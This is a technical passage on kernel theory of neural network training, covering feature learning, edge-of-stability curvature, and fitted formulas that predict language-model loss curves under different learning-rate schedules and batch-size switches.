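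With standard initial weights, the kernel from epoch 0 already predicted the training well. The weights moved by about 60 percent of their initial length, yet the kernel changed little, even in a network this small. The results differed when Chiefa and colleagues shrank the initial weights. They set the variance of each layer's weights to (2/(n_in + n_out))^g, where n_in and n_out are the numbers of units on either side of the layer, and g = 1 is the usual choice.

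| g | Independent directions in the initial kernel | Epoch at which the loss drops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | no plateau |
| 3 | 33 | about 2,500 |
| 4 | 25 | about 5,400 |
| 5 | 15 | more than 10,000 |

When the weights are tiny, the activation function (tanh) is nearly linear, so each output can only combine the functions 1, x and log x, which are too few to fit the target. The loss plateaus until the weights grow enough for the nonlinearity to matter, then drops suddenly. The initial kernel predicts the network's behavior on the plateau but not the drop.

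Feature learning gave no advantage on this problem. Validation loss was lowest and training was fastest at g of about 0.6, where the kernel formula was also most accurate. This is the opposite of the result on images, and it fits the CIFAR-10 comparison, which showed that whether a fixed kernel performs worse than feature learning depends on the task and the architecture.

### A target that fixed kernels learn slowly

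A small calculation shows why moving features can save so much data. Let each input be a list of 100 coordinates, each +1 or −1 at random, and let the label be

y = ± x_a ± x_a x_b ± x_a x_b x_c

The teacher's three coordinates a, b and c and its three signs are drawn at random and are not given to the student. The label has variance 3, with each term contributing 1.

Take any kernel chosen before seeing the labels. Trained on n examples, the student's prediction is a weighted sum of n functions, K(x, x₁) to K(x, x_n), so it lies in a space of at most n dimensions. There are 161,700 possible products of three coordinates, all uncorrelated with one another. The shares of these products that an n-dimensional space can contain add up to at most n, so on average the space contains at most n/161,700 of the one the teacher picked. Averaged over teachers, the squared error is therefore at least

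1 − n/161,700

With 10,000 examples it is at least 0.94. Getting it below 0.5 takes about 81,000 examples, and no choice of kernel can reduce that number.

A student that can choose its features during training needs far fewer examples. It can multiply the label by each coordinate and average over 500 examples. The average is close to ±1 for x_a and close to 0 for the other 99 coordinates, with a standard error of about 0.08, which is small enough to identify x_a. Testing the 99 products x_a x_j in the same way identifies x_b, and testing the 98 products x_a x_b x_j then identifies x_c. This takes 297 tests in total, whereas the fixed kernel has to cover all 161,700 possible triples of coordinates.

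A network trained by gradient descent can follow a path similar to this search without running it explicitly. The hidden weights on x_a grow first, and nonlinear units that respond to x_a then make its products with other coordinates easier to learn. Bordelon and colleagues, in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, cite earlier theory showing large gains from feature learning on such "staircase" targets when inputs have many coordinates.

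The staircase matters, though, because if the label were x_a x_b x_c alone, its average product with each coordinate would be zero and the search would have nothing to start from. Feature learning helps when the easy parts of a target help the network find the hard parts.

### A solvable model with moving features

The staircase says nothing about power laws, which are what kernel theory is best at. Bordelon and colleagues asked when moving features improve the exponent of the loss. Their student has M features, each a mixture of the teacher's features φ:

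f(x) = (1/M) ⟨w, A φ(x)⟩

The matrix A holds the mixing coefficients and starts at random. If A never changes, this is the random-feature student of the earlier sections. Here SGD trains both w and A, and a parameter ρ (γ in the paper) sets how fast A moves, with ρ = 0 giving lazy training. The model also restricts changes in A to what the M initial features can express. Without that restriction, a student with a single feature could fit any target, and model size would not matter.

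For large M and no gradient noise, the essential behaviour follows from one extra quantity, q = |w|²/M. Training A makes every mode learn faster, by a factor of about 1 + ρq. Meanwhile q grows at a rate proportional to the average of f(x) times the remaining error. Suppose the loss falls as t^(−χ), with χ still unknown. That average falls at the same rate, so for χ below 1

q ~ t^(1−χ)

and the intrinsic time that the modes experience is

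t + ρ t^(2−χ) up to constants

The second part eventually dominates. In a fixed kernel the noiseless loss falls as the intrinsic time to the power −s, so χ has to equal s(2 − χ), which gives

χ = 2s/(1+s)

This exponent is larger than s whenever s is below 1. When s is above 1, a student can represent the target with weights of finite total size, so q levels off and the loss still falls as t^(−s), but with a better constant. A target is therefore hard here if s < 1. Fitting a hard target forces the weights to keep growing, which keeps speeding up the kernel.

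The faster decay begins at a time of about ρ^(−1/(1−χ)). For s = 0.5, χ is 2/3, so with ρ = 0.1 it begins at about 1,000. The next table uses s = 0.5 and β = 4.

| | Lazy | Feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against training time | t^(−0.5) | t^(−0.67) |
| Loss against model size, fully trained | M^(−2) | M^(−2) |
| Extra training time when M doubles | 16 times | 8 times |
| Loss against compute C | C^(−0.4) | C^(−0.5) |

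In general, the compute exponent for s < 1 rises from sβ/(1+β) to 2sβ/(2+β+sβ). The best model size also grows faster with the compute budget C. In the example where it grows as C^(1/5) for the lazy student, it grows as C^(1/4) with feature learning. The error floor does not improve, because the student is still limited to its initial M features. For very hard tasks, the time exponent nearly doubles. For the residual networks on CIFAR-5M, where s is about 0.075, feature learning would reduce the factor by which training time must grow to halve the loss from about 10,000 to about 140.

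The model also helps explain Karkada and colleagues' finding that feature-learning networks learn a mode in a time of about λ^(−1/2). The model learns a mode when λ t^(2−χ) reaches about 1, which takes a time of about λ^(−1/(2−χ)). As the task gets harder, χ goes to zero and this time approaches λ^(−1/2).

Bordelon and colleagues tested the predicted exponents on real nonlinear networks. Inputs were points on a circle, and the target was a sum of waves cos(kθ) with coefficients k^(−p). The networks had four layers of 512 units, were parametrised to learn features, and used activation functions of the form ReLU to the power m. For this architecture, the initial kernel's theoretical exponents are β = 2m and s = (2p − 1)/(2m). With p = 1, an ordinary ReLU network has s = 0.5 and its loss is predicted to fall as t^(−0.67). Squaring the ReLU lowers s to 0.25 and changes the prediction to t^(−0.4).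 The measured slopes followed the formula closely across different targets and activations, including cases with s above 1, where feature learning did not change the exponent.

This is a demanding test because the exponents came from the initial kernel and the target rather than a fit to the loss. The predictions also held on a million generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, a convolutional network followed the predicted slope for a while and then did better than predicted, most clearly when feature learning was strong.

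A plausible cause of the failure is that new features in the model are always linear combinations of the old ones, and feature learning mostly changes the speed of training. A deep network can build features that its initial kernel barely contains, as on the staircase. The theory also assumes squared loss and plain SGD. Since χ rises with s, the theory further predicts that an architecture that beats another in the lazy regime should also beat it when both learn features. This is easy to check, and if it holds, kernel calculations that take little compute could help in choosing architectures. Bordelon and colleagues say that this needs more testing, but in the fully connected and convolutional results from CIFAR-10, the three architectures rank in the same order with and without a fixed kernel.

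### Curvature that rises to the limit of stability

A fixed kernel gives a quadratic loss, which has the same curvature everywhere, so gradient descent diverges if its step size is above the stability limit. In a network, the curvature instead changes during training until gradient descent is only just stable.

Two weights are enough to see it. Let the student be f = ab, with loss ½(ab − y)². At any point where ab = y, the curvature in the steepest direction is a² + b². Under gradient flow the difference D = a² − b² stays constant, so

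a² + b² = √(D² + 4f²)

and the curvature rises as the output f grows from zero towards y. With D = 1 and y = 1 it goes from 1 to 2.24. Learning itself makes the loss surface steeper.

Finite steps push the other way. With r = ab − y, one step of gradient descent turns D into

D (1 − η²r²)

so every step taken while the error is nonzero shrinks D slightly, and a smaller D means a flatter minimum. If the error is tiny the effect is negligible. But suppose the student sits beside a minimum that is too steep for its learning rate. The error then grows with each step and changes sign each time, D shrinks faster and faster, and the student slides along the valley to a flatter minimum where it can settle. For y = 1 and η = 0.5 the limit on the curvature, 2/η, is 4. Starting at a = 2.19 and b = 0.47, beside a minimum of curvature 5, the student swings with growing amplitude for nine steps, until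 its error is about 0.85, and then converges to a minimum of curvature about 3. On a quadratic with curvature 5 the same swings would grow for ever.

Chiefa and colleagues measured both parts of this in their physics fit. At the standard initial scale, the curvature began at 95 percent of the stability limit and ended at about the limit. With larger initial weights, it started above the limit and fell to it. With slightly smaller weights, it started below the limit and rose to it, and for g of 2 or more it was still rising when training stopped. When they cut the learning rate so that the fits with large weights started just below the limit, the curvature stayed much closer to its initial value. Researchers call training at the limit the edge of stability.

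In the schedule theory for hard tasks, training runs for a long time at the largest stable learning rate, which is fixed at 2/λ₁. A network's curvature adjusts to the learning rate, so its largest stable rate isn't fixed, and a rate that would make the kernel model diverge can instead move the network to a region of lower curvature. This may be one reason large learning rates helped the networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

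The edge of stability also limits corrections for finite step size. Guo and colleagues started from the exact path-kernel formula, which integrates the changing NTK over the whole training run, and added a term with a factor of η/2, where η is the learning rate. In this term, the curvature of the loss reweights the kernel. At the edge of stability the largest curvature is 2/η, so in that direction the correction is as large as the term it corrects.

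### Kernels taken from a trained network

Defenders of the kernel model can reply that the initial kernel was the wrong one to use. Once a network has learned its features, the rest of training might look like kernel regression with the kernel it has by then.

To test this, Fort and colleagues trained the residual network normally for some number of epochs, replaced it with its linear expansion, and trained the linear model from there. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of switching at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 epochs of a 200-epoch run, the linear model reached the same test error as full training, so a fixed kernel was enough for roughly the last half of the run or more. Before that, a fixed kernel was not enough. During the first few epochs, the network beat its linear expansion even when they continued training it at a very low learning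 rate, so large steps can't fully explain the gap.

Vyas and colleagues asked whether one such kernel could explain how the error falls with more data. They trained the network on m images, extracted its NTK, and used that kernel to fit n images from scratch. With m = n, the kernel closely matched the network's error, so all the improvement over the initial kernel is in the learned kernel. But the kernel depended on m. When fitted to only 500 images, it kept getting better as m rose from 500 to about a million. Holding m fixed as n grew removed the good scaling. Kernels from 16,000 and 64,000 images had data exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, worse than the untrained kernel's 0.185, although the one from 64,000 images had the lower error of the two. This is probably because a trained kernel already captures the easy part of the task, which leaves mostly the hard part to be learned from more data.

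In the physics fit with small initial weights, Chiefa and colleagues found that the formula with the last epoch's kernel reached the right final functions, but did so within 500 epochs, while the real network was still on its plateau. With standard initial weights and the kernel from epoch 15,000, the formula tracked the trained network at every stage they checked, apart from one function in a region that the data hardly constrain. About 30 of the kernel's 106 modes were enough to recover the target. Running the formula to 10 million epochs brought in the remaining modes, which mostly fitted noise and spoiled the result.

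Kernel theory does best when someone hands it a trained kernel and asks only how well that kernel will generalise. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, took NTKs from residual networks, some untrained and some pretrained on ImageNet, and fitted them to five other image data sets by ridge regression. To predict the test loss they used an old estimator, generalised cross-validation:

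predicted test loss = training loss / (average of δ/(δ + μ_i))²

Here δ is the ridge and the μ_i are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix on the training images. The average in the denominator estimates the ratio δ/κ, which links training and test loss in the finite-sample theory. The prediction requires neither test images nor the true eigenvalues. Across data sets, sample sizes and ridges, its correlation with the measured loss was between 0.979 and 0.999. Estimates based on the size of the student's weights were negatively correlated with the loss, because the weights kept growing while the loss fell, as expected for targets with s below 1.

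Wei and colleagues also estimated the two exponents before and after pretraining. In the symbols used here:

| Data set | Kernel | β | s | sβ | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | untrained | 1.66 | 0.12 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion MNIST | pretrained | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | untrained | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | pretrained | 1.27 | 0.14 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
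| CIFAR-100 | untrained | 1.48 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100 | pretrained | 1.26 | 0.10 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretraining lowered β every time, so the pretrained kernel is richer. Compressing images into a few useful dimensions would have raised β. The gain came from better alignment between the target and the kernel. On CIFAR-10 the product sβ nearly tripled, so pretraining must have changed the eigenfunctions. Halving the loss there would take more than 100,000 times as much data with the untrained kernel, and about 70 times as much with the pretrained one.

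Here a kernel from a trained network has the steeper learning curve, while for Vyas and colleagues it had the flatter one. The experiments differ in what the kernel had already seen. The dog-and-horse kernels came from the same task that they were then asked to learn, whereas the ImageNet kernels brought general features to a new one. (One group also measured classification error and the other squared error.)

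That second situation is fine-tuning, where a fixed kernel should work best, provided the new task changes the weights only a little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) applies the kernel approach to fine-tuning language models. For the image networks, Wei and colleagues compared the pretrained kernel with ordinary fine-tuning of every weight and with regression on the last layer's activations alone. The figures are test errors in percent.

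| Data set | Fine-tuning | Pretrained NTK | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.9 | 19.0 | 33.9 |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| Food-101 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 33.7 |

On all four data sets, the kernel closes most of the performance gap between training only the last layer and fine-tuning the whole network. It still makes a fifth to a half more errors than a network whose features change during training, even when the initial features were good.

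## Predicting the loss curves of language models

A network that learns features does not follow a fixed kernel, but its loss curve may still have the form that kernel regression gives. Language models are the obvious place to check this because their developers can often afford only one full-size run. A formula that predicted the loss under an untried schedule would save them a lot of money. Two such formulas, both fitted to recorded losses, came before the functional scaling law (FSL), which is close to one of them.

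### The Momentum Law

The Chinchilla formula gives only the final loss of a run that has completed its schedule. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, looked for a formula that covers every step. They had noticed that the loss drops sharply when the learning rate decays, and that it lags behind. When they lowered the rate and then raised it again, the loss turned upwards some time after the rate did. Their Momentum Law for the loss after k steps is

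L_k = L₀ + A t_k^(−s) − C Σ_i Δ_i (1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−i))

Here t_k is the intrinsic time, Δ_i = η_{i−1} − η_i is the cut in the learning rate at step i, and q is a constant just below 1, set by hand to 0.999 in the experiments. Each cut lowers the loss gradually, by 1,000 × CΔ_i in total, with half of that reduction in about the first 700 steps. With q fixed, there are four constants to fit.

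Tissue and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 594 million parameters for 20,000 steps with AdamW, once at a constant rate and once with cosine decay. The fit gave L₀ = 2.628, A = 0.429, s = 0.55 and C = 0.411. For a peak rate of 0.0002, these constants imply the following final losses:

| Steps | Constant | Cosine | WSD, decay over last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.921 | 2.979 | 2.890 |
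| 100,000 | 2.711 | 2.667 | 2.634 |

Cosine decay halves the intrinsic time, which outweighs the benefit of decay in a short run but not in a long one. WSD reduces the intrinsic time by only a tenth and gets most or all of the benefit. The same constants predicted the whole loss curves of 60,000-step runs under four other schedules, including WSD and a cyclic one, with a mean error of about 0.2 percent.

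The law still has a serious flaw. In it, noise fades with the number of steps, but noise actually fades only as intrinsic time passes. Rearranging the sum turns the last term into a constant plus C Σ_i η_i q^(k−i), which is linear in every learning rate, so the predicted loss is lowest when each rate is either at its peak or at zero. For the 100,000-step run, the best schedule under this formula holds the peak rate and then sets it to zero for the last 5,100 steps. But the weights do not move at a rate of zero, so the loss cannot change during those steps.

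### The Multi-Power Law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, proved that the Momentum Law's best schedule collapses, and built a replacement from simple experiments. They trained a model at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, cut the rate to 0.00009, and compared the loss with that of a run that never cut its rate, at equal intrinsic time. The gap grew to about 0.09. A fitted exponential levelled off within 500 steps, while the measured gap kept rising slowly for thousands, as a power law does. The final size of the gap was roughly proportional to the size of the cut, and it hardly depended on what the learning rate had done earlier. Adding up the effects of all the cuts gives

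L_k = L₀ + A t_k^(−s) − C Σ_i Δ_i [1 − (1 + c η_i^(−g) (t_k − t_i))^(−ν)]

with seven constants to fit: L₀, A, C, c and the exponents s, g and ν. (Luo and colleagues write β for ν, but it is not the capacity exponent.)

The slow rise is the most interesting part for kernel regression because the forgetting kernel is also a power law, whereas an exponential would have suggested a single mode.

### The FSL as a fitting formula

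To get from the FSL to a formula of this kind, Li and colleagues write the learning rate at any moment as the peak rate minus all the cuts so far. The noise integral then splits into two parts. One is the noise of a run that stays at its peak rate, which approaches a constant plus a multiple of the signal term, so L₀ and the t^(−s) term can absorb it. The other is the noise that each cut has avoided since it happened, and it comes with a minus sign. The forgetting kernel, integrated over an elapsed time u, is proportional to 1 − (1+u)^(−(1−1/β)). Li and colleagues treat the student's own error as constant after each cut, at the value t_i^(−s) it had then, and arrive at

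L_k = L₀ + c₁ t_k^(−s) − c₂ Σ_i Δ_i (c₃ + t_i^(−s)) [1 − (1 + c₄(t_k − t_i))^(−ν)]

The theory requires ν = 1 − 1/β, but they leave ν free. For a model of fixed size, the approximation error is also absorbed into L₀, and seven constants remain.

The formula is an educated guess, because its derivation goes further than the theorem allows. The FSL gives each term only up to a constant factor, so the difference between two terms can have almost any value and even the wrong sign. L₀ now also includes noise specific to one peak learning rate and batch size, so the fitted constants should not carry over to others.

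| Formula | Gain after a cut | Clock | Constants to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum Law | exponential approach to a limit | steps | 4, with q set by hand |
| Multi-Power Law | power-law approach | intrinsic time, rescaled by the current rate | 7 |
| FSL | power-law approach, larger for early cuts | intrinsic time | 7 |

If c₃ is much larger than t_i^(−s), so that label noise dominates, the FSL formula becomes the Multi-Power Law with g = 0. Luo and colleagues derived a version of their law for SGD on a quadratic loss with Gaussian gradient noise. Substituting the power laws of kernel regression into its exponents gives the same exponents, s and 1 − 1/β, although those power laws fall outside the range their theorem covers. Li and colleagues thank Luo's group for sharing the work that inspired theirs, so the match between the two formulas is not a coincidence.

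### Predictions for schedules outside the fit

Li and colleagues trained Llama models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They fitted the formula to one loss curve per model, from a run with the 8-1-1 schedule. This schedule keeps the learning rate at its peak for the first 80 percent of the run, then divides it by √10 at the 80 and 90 percent marks. With the constants fixed, the formula reproduced the loss curves under cosine decay and WSD at both sizes. They left out the warmup steps. The formula also worked in similar tests on GPT-2 and on runs of 17,000 to 134,000 steps.

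Luo and colleagues reported their errors in numbers. They fitted three runs of at most 24,000 steps (constant, cosine and two-stage) and tested the result on unseen schedules, some of them three times as long. The table gives the mean absolute error in the loss:

| Parameters | Momentum Law | Multi-Power Law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

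The Multi-Power Law is the most accurate at every model size, though at 25 million parameters its margin is smaller than the variation between random seeds, which is about 0.001. It also tracked the loss under a cyclic learning-rate schedule and under one that moved between randomly chosen rates. Its accuracy fell as the peak rate rose. On the 25-million-parameter model, the share of variation it explained (R²) went from 0.9975 at a peak of 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006. The decline is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if large learning rates change the curvature of the loss.

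### Training on the schedule that the formula ranks best

A formula that only interpolates between familiar schedules would fail if someone used it to search for the best one, because the search would favour schedules whose loss the formula underestimates. The Momentum Law fails in this way. Li and colleagues ran such a search with the FSL, which they had fitted to the 8-1-1 run of a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion parameters (a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token). They minimised the predicted final loss over all schedules that start at the given peak and never rise. The resulting schedule resembled WSD, but its final learning rate was far below the usual tenth of the peak. When they trained the model on this schedule with the same 20 billion tokens, its final loss was lower than under cosine, WSD or 8-1-1.

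The optimised schedule gives a modest but worthwhile gain. On a 400-million-parameter Llama model, WSD schedules with three different decay lengths all ended near the cosine loss, and the optimised schedule beat them by about 0.01. Based on the constants that Tissue and colleagues fitted to their own model, a run of around 100,000 steps would need about 25 percent more steps to lower the loss by 0.01.

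Lowering the final learning rate almost to zero seems to matter little. Li and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model on 40 billion tokens and found little difference when WSD decayed the rate from 0.001 to 0.0000001 instead of stopping at 0.0001. The theory can explain this, at least if the decay is exponential. Decaying to a ten-thousandth of the peak rate covers only 28 percent as much intrinsic time as decaying to a tenth in the same number of steps. The last steps add less noise, but the older noise has less time to fade.

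Luo and colleagues also found optimised schedules that resemble WSD. These beat cosine decay by more than 0.02, and they beat WSD even after the team had tuned its decay length. Changing only WSD's final learning rate did not close the gap. During the decay, the learning rate in their best schedule roughly follows (1 − x)^1.5, where x runs from 0 to 1. The 400-million-parameter model also scored higher than it did with cosine decay on five of six language benchmarks, by up to 2.2 percentage points, and scored almost the same on the sixth.

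### Switching to a larger batch

Wang and colleagues tested the theory's batch-size predictions on models with 50 million to 1.1 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens, all trained with AdamW. The most detailed test used a 200-million-parameter Llama model and 10 billion tokens. They switched from a batch of 256 sequences to one of 512 at 17 points, including the start and the end, and repeated each run several times. Switching after about 70 percent of the tokens gave the lowest final loss.

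At larger scale they compared fewer options. A 1.1-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, trained on a trillion tokens, ended with a lower loss when its batch doubled after 600 billion tokens than after 300 billion. A similar model trained on 400 billion tokens also did better with later switches, whether the batch doubled or quadrupled. Later switches still did better when the batch grew in three or four stages. In a small trial with a 50-million-parameter model, keeping the learning rate constant and doubling the batch at 70, 80 and 90 percent of the run worked about as well as cosine decay or WSD.

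The FSL also predicts how the best switching point moves as the data grows. Let D be the total number of tokens and P* the number processed before the best switch. For hard tasks, D − P* should grow as a power of D below 1. Wang and colleagues searched for P* at 12 data sizes between 1.3 and 5 billion tokens, with a 50-million-parameter model, and fitted

D − P* = 0.448 D^0.813

with both quantities in billions of tokens. The large batch's share falls from 43 percent of the data at 1.3 billion tokens to 33 percent at 5 billion. Extended to 10 billion, the formula gives 29 percent, in line with the 70 percent switching point of the larger model. Still, the whole range of D is less than a factor of four, and the search had a resolution of D/32, so the fall from 43 to 33 percent is only about three grid steps. I would not extrapolate it to a trillion tokens, where it gives 12 percent.

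Results on the critical batch size, the largest batch that does not waste data, only partly support the FSL. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that in language models this size grows mainly with the amount of data and hardly with model size. The FSL also predicts that model size matters little. But for SGD with a decaying learning rate, it predicts that the critical batch size grows with data only on easy tasks, whereas it predicts late switching on hard ones.

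### Whether the exponents agree

If language models really followed the FSL, different experiments should lead to similar values of s and β. The switching exponent alone cannot settle them. In the theory it equals (s+1)/(2−1/β), and setting this to 0.813 gives one equation for two unknowns:

s = 0.626 − 0.813/β

This gives s = 0.22 for β = 2 and s = 0.42 for β = 4. Other experiments give further equations, one of which uses Li and colleagues' result that the best decay has the shape (1 − x)^(2β−1).

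| Measurement | Quantity in the theory | Value | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum Law fit (Tissue and colleagues) | s | 0.55 | s = 0.55 |
| Gain after a single cut (Luo and colleagues) | 1 − 1/β | 0.15 in one fit, 0.4 as a fixed setting | β = 1.2 or 1.7 |
| Shape of the optimised decay (Luo and colleagues) | 2β − 1 | 1.5 | β = 1.25 |
| Best switching point (Wang and colleagues) | (s+1)/(2−1/β) | 0.813 | s = 0.626 − 0.813/β |

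The two estimates of β from Luo and colleagues are roughly compatible, and they are close to the effective β of about 1.2 implied by the best setting of the ADANA optimiser. But the results are not consistent overall. With β = 1.25 or below, the switching equation gives a negative s, which the theory does not allow. With β = 1.7, it gives s = 0.14, far from 0.55. If s is 0.55 and β is 1.7 or less, the task is easy, so it would be best to use the large batch from the start. Wang and colleagues did not find this.

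If we take sβ = 0.34 from the model-size exponent in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, we get more sensible values, β = 1.84 and s = 0.18. These values describe a hard task, which late switching also suggests, and they give 1 − 1/β = 0.46, near the 0.4 that worked for Luo and colleagues. But they also imply that the loss during a run would fall only as t^(−0.18), and that the best decay exponent would be 2.7 instead of 1.5.

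The exponents may disagree because the models, data and batch sizes differ, or because the decay exponent of 1.5 comes from a formula with the extra factor η^(−g), for which the 2β − 1 rule need not hold. Adam is a weaker explanation. In the theory of SignSGD, the square root of the batch size replaces the batch size in both the noise and the data budget, and the switching equation keeps its form with the effective exponents 2s and β/2. All these runs used AdamW or a similar optimizer, so their effective exponents should at least be comparable with one another. So far, nobody has shown that one pair of exponents describes a language model.

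### What an accurate fit can establish

The theory assumes squared loss, plain SGD and fixed features, whereas language models are trained with cross-entropy loss and adaptive optimisers, and they learn features. Luo and colleagues argue that any smooth loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, but that addresses only the difference in loss function.

A formula can predict loss curves accurately without correctly describing how networks train. The Momentum Law implies that training can make progress at a zero learning rate, yet it predicted the loss under unseen schedules to within 0.2 percent. Most schedules in use lower the learning rate gradually, and any formula that combines a falling power law with a delayed drop in loss after each cut will closely predict their loss curves.

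The exponents in such a formula are also poorly determined. Suppose, using the constants of Tissue and colleagues, that the true loss at a constant rate is 2.628 + 0.429 t^(−0.55). Between t = 1 and t = 4, which is 5,000 to 20,000 steps, the curve 2.462 + 0.595 t^(−0.35) stays within about 0.008 of it, or 0.3 percent, even though their irreducible losses differ by 0.17 and their values of s by a third. At 60,000 steps the curves are 0.026 apart, a detectable gap. Long extrapolations therefore constrain the exponents much more than close fits do. Luo and colleagues extended their law to runs three to five times longer, and Tissue and colleagues applied theirs to a run ten times longer, in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

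The FSL does not easily explain why the gain from decaying the learning rate can grow with model size. Tissue and colleagues found this growth when they compared constant-rate runs with WSD runs at several model sizes, and they added a power of the model size to the decay term of their law. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026), which uses the same term for models trained on both text and images, finds that the gain grows with size for text but stays about constant for captions. In kernel regression, the noise at a constant rate is proportional to the sum of the student's eigenvalues. With β = 1.25, going from a thousand features to a million raises this sum by only 15 percent.

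Other regularities fit the FSL well but also fit other formulas. Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that the loss curves of networks of different sizes fall onto one curve when each network gets the best amount of compute for its size and both compute and loss are divided by their final values. They call this scaling collapse. Kernel regression without noise also produces it, because a student's excess risk is M^(−sβ) times a function of t/M^β, and the best training time is proportional to M^β. But the Chinchilla formula gives the same collapse for the loss above its floor if the best split of compute between model size and data keeps the model term and the data term in a fixed ratio, since every curve then has the same shape once rescaled. The collapse is therefore evidence for power laws, and kernel regression is only one way to get them.

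The slow, power-law fading of noise after a cut in the learning rate is the stronger evidence for the kernel picture, because the theory gives a reason to expect it and the Momentum Law does not. Against the picture, the stronger evidence is the factor η^(−g) in the Multi-Power Law, since with a fixed quadratic loss the fading of old noise depends only on the intrinsic time that has passed, not on the current learning rate. Luo and colleagues needed this factor to fit their two-stage runs, and they suspect that changing the learning rate changes the local shape of the loss, as it does at the edge of stability.

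### Other explanations of warmup-stable-decay

At least two explanations for the success of WSD do not involve kernels. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the loss surface of a language model resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. A large learning rate makes the weights bounce between the sides while they move quickly along the river, and decaying the learning rate lets them settle to the bottom. Tissue and colleagues describe a similar surface, a slide with curved walls.

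Much of this valley picture is already present in kernel regression, where the modes with large eigenvalues correspond to the steep sides and those with small eigenvalues to the river. Kernel regression adds that there is no clean division between the two. If the valley had only one steep curvature and one gentle one, noise on the sides would decay exponentially after a learning rate cut, and the two-stage runs of Luo and colleagues are evidence against that. If it had a whole range of curvatures, the noise would decay as a power law, and the valley picture would differ from kernel regression only if the valley changed shape during training.

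Schaipp and colleagues compare the learning-rate schedules used to train large models with a worst-case bound from convex optimisation, and find that the bound and actual training behave alike. The bound needs no assumption about eigenvalues, so it is more general than the kernel theory, but it does not explain why the best decay should differ between data sets or architectures. In the kernel theory, that difference comes from β.

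The shape of the decay might therefore help distinguish between the explanations, but the published findings conflict. Defazio et al. and Bergsma et al. favour a linear decay, Hägele et al. favour 1 − √x, and Luo et al. favour (1 − x)^1.5. Part of the conflict may come from the length of the decay. In runs of 50,000 steps, Tissue et al. found that 1 − √x beat cosine when the decay took 10 percent of the run and lost to it when the decay took 50 percent, as their formula had predicted. In the kernel theory, a linear decay is exactly optimal only for β = 1, and an exponent of 1.5 corresponds to β = 1.25, so all the proposals are near the bottom of the allowed range, where noise fades slowest.

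The long constant phase is even less informative. In the theory it indicates a hard task, because the best learning rate reaches the stability limit. But Luo et al. and Li et al. both fixed the peak rate before searching for the best schedule. If that peak is below the best one for the run, the optimised schedule will stay at it for a long time even on an easy task. Repeating the search with several peak rates would show whether the constant phase remains when the peak is high enough.
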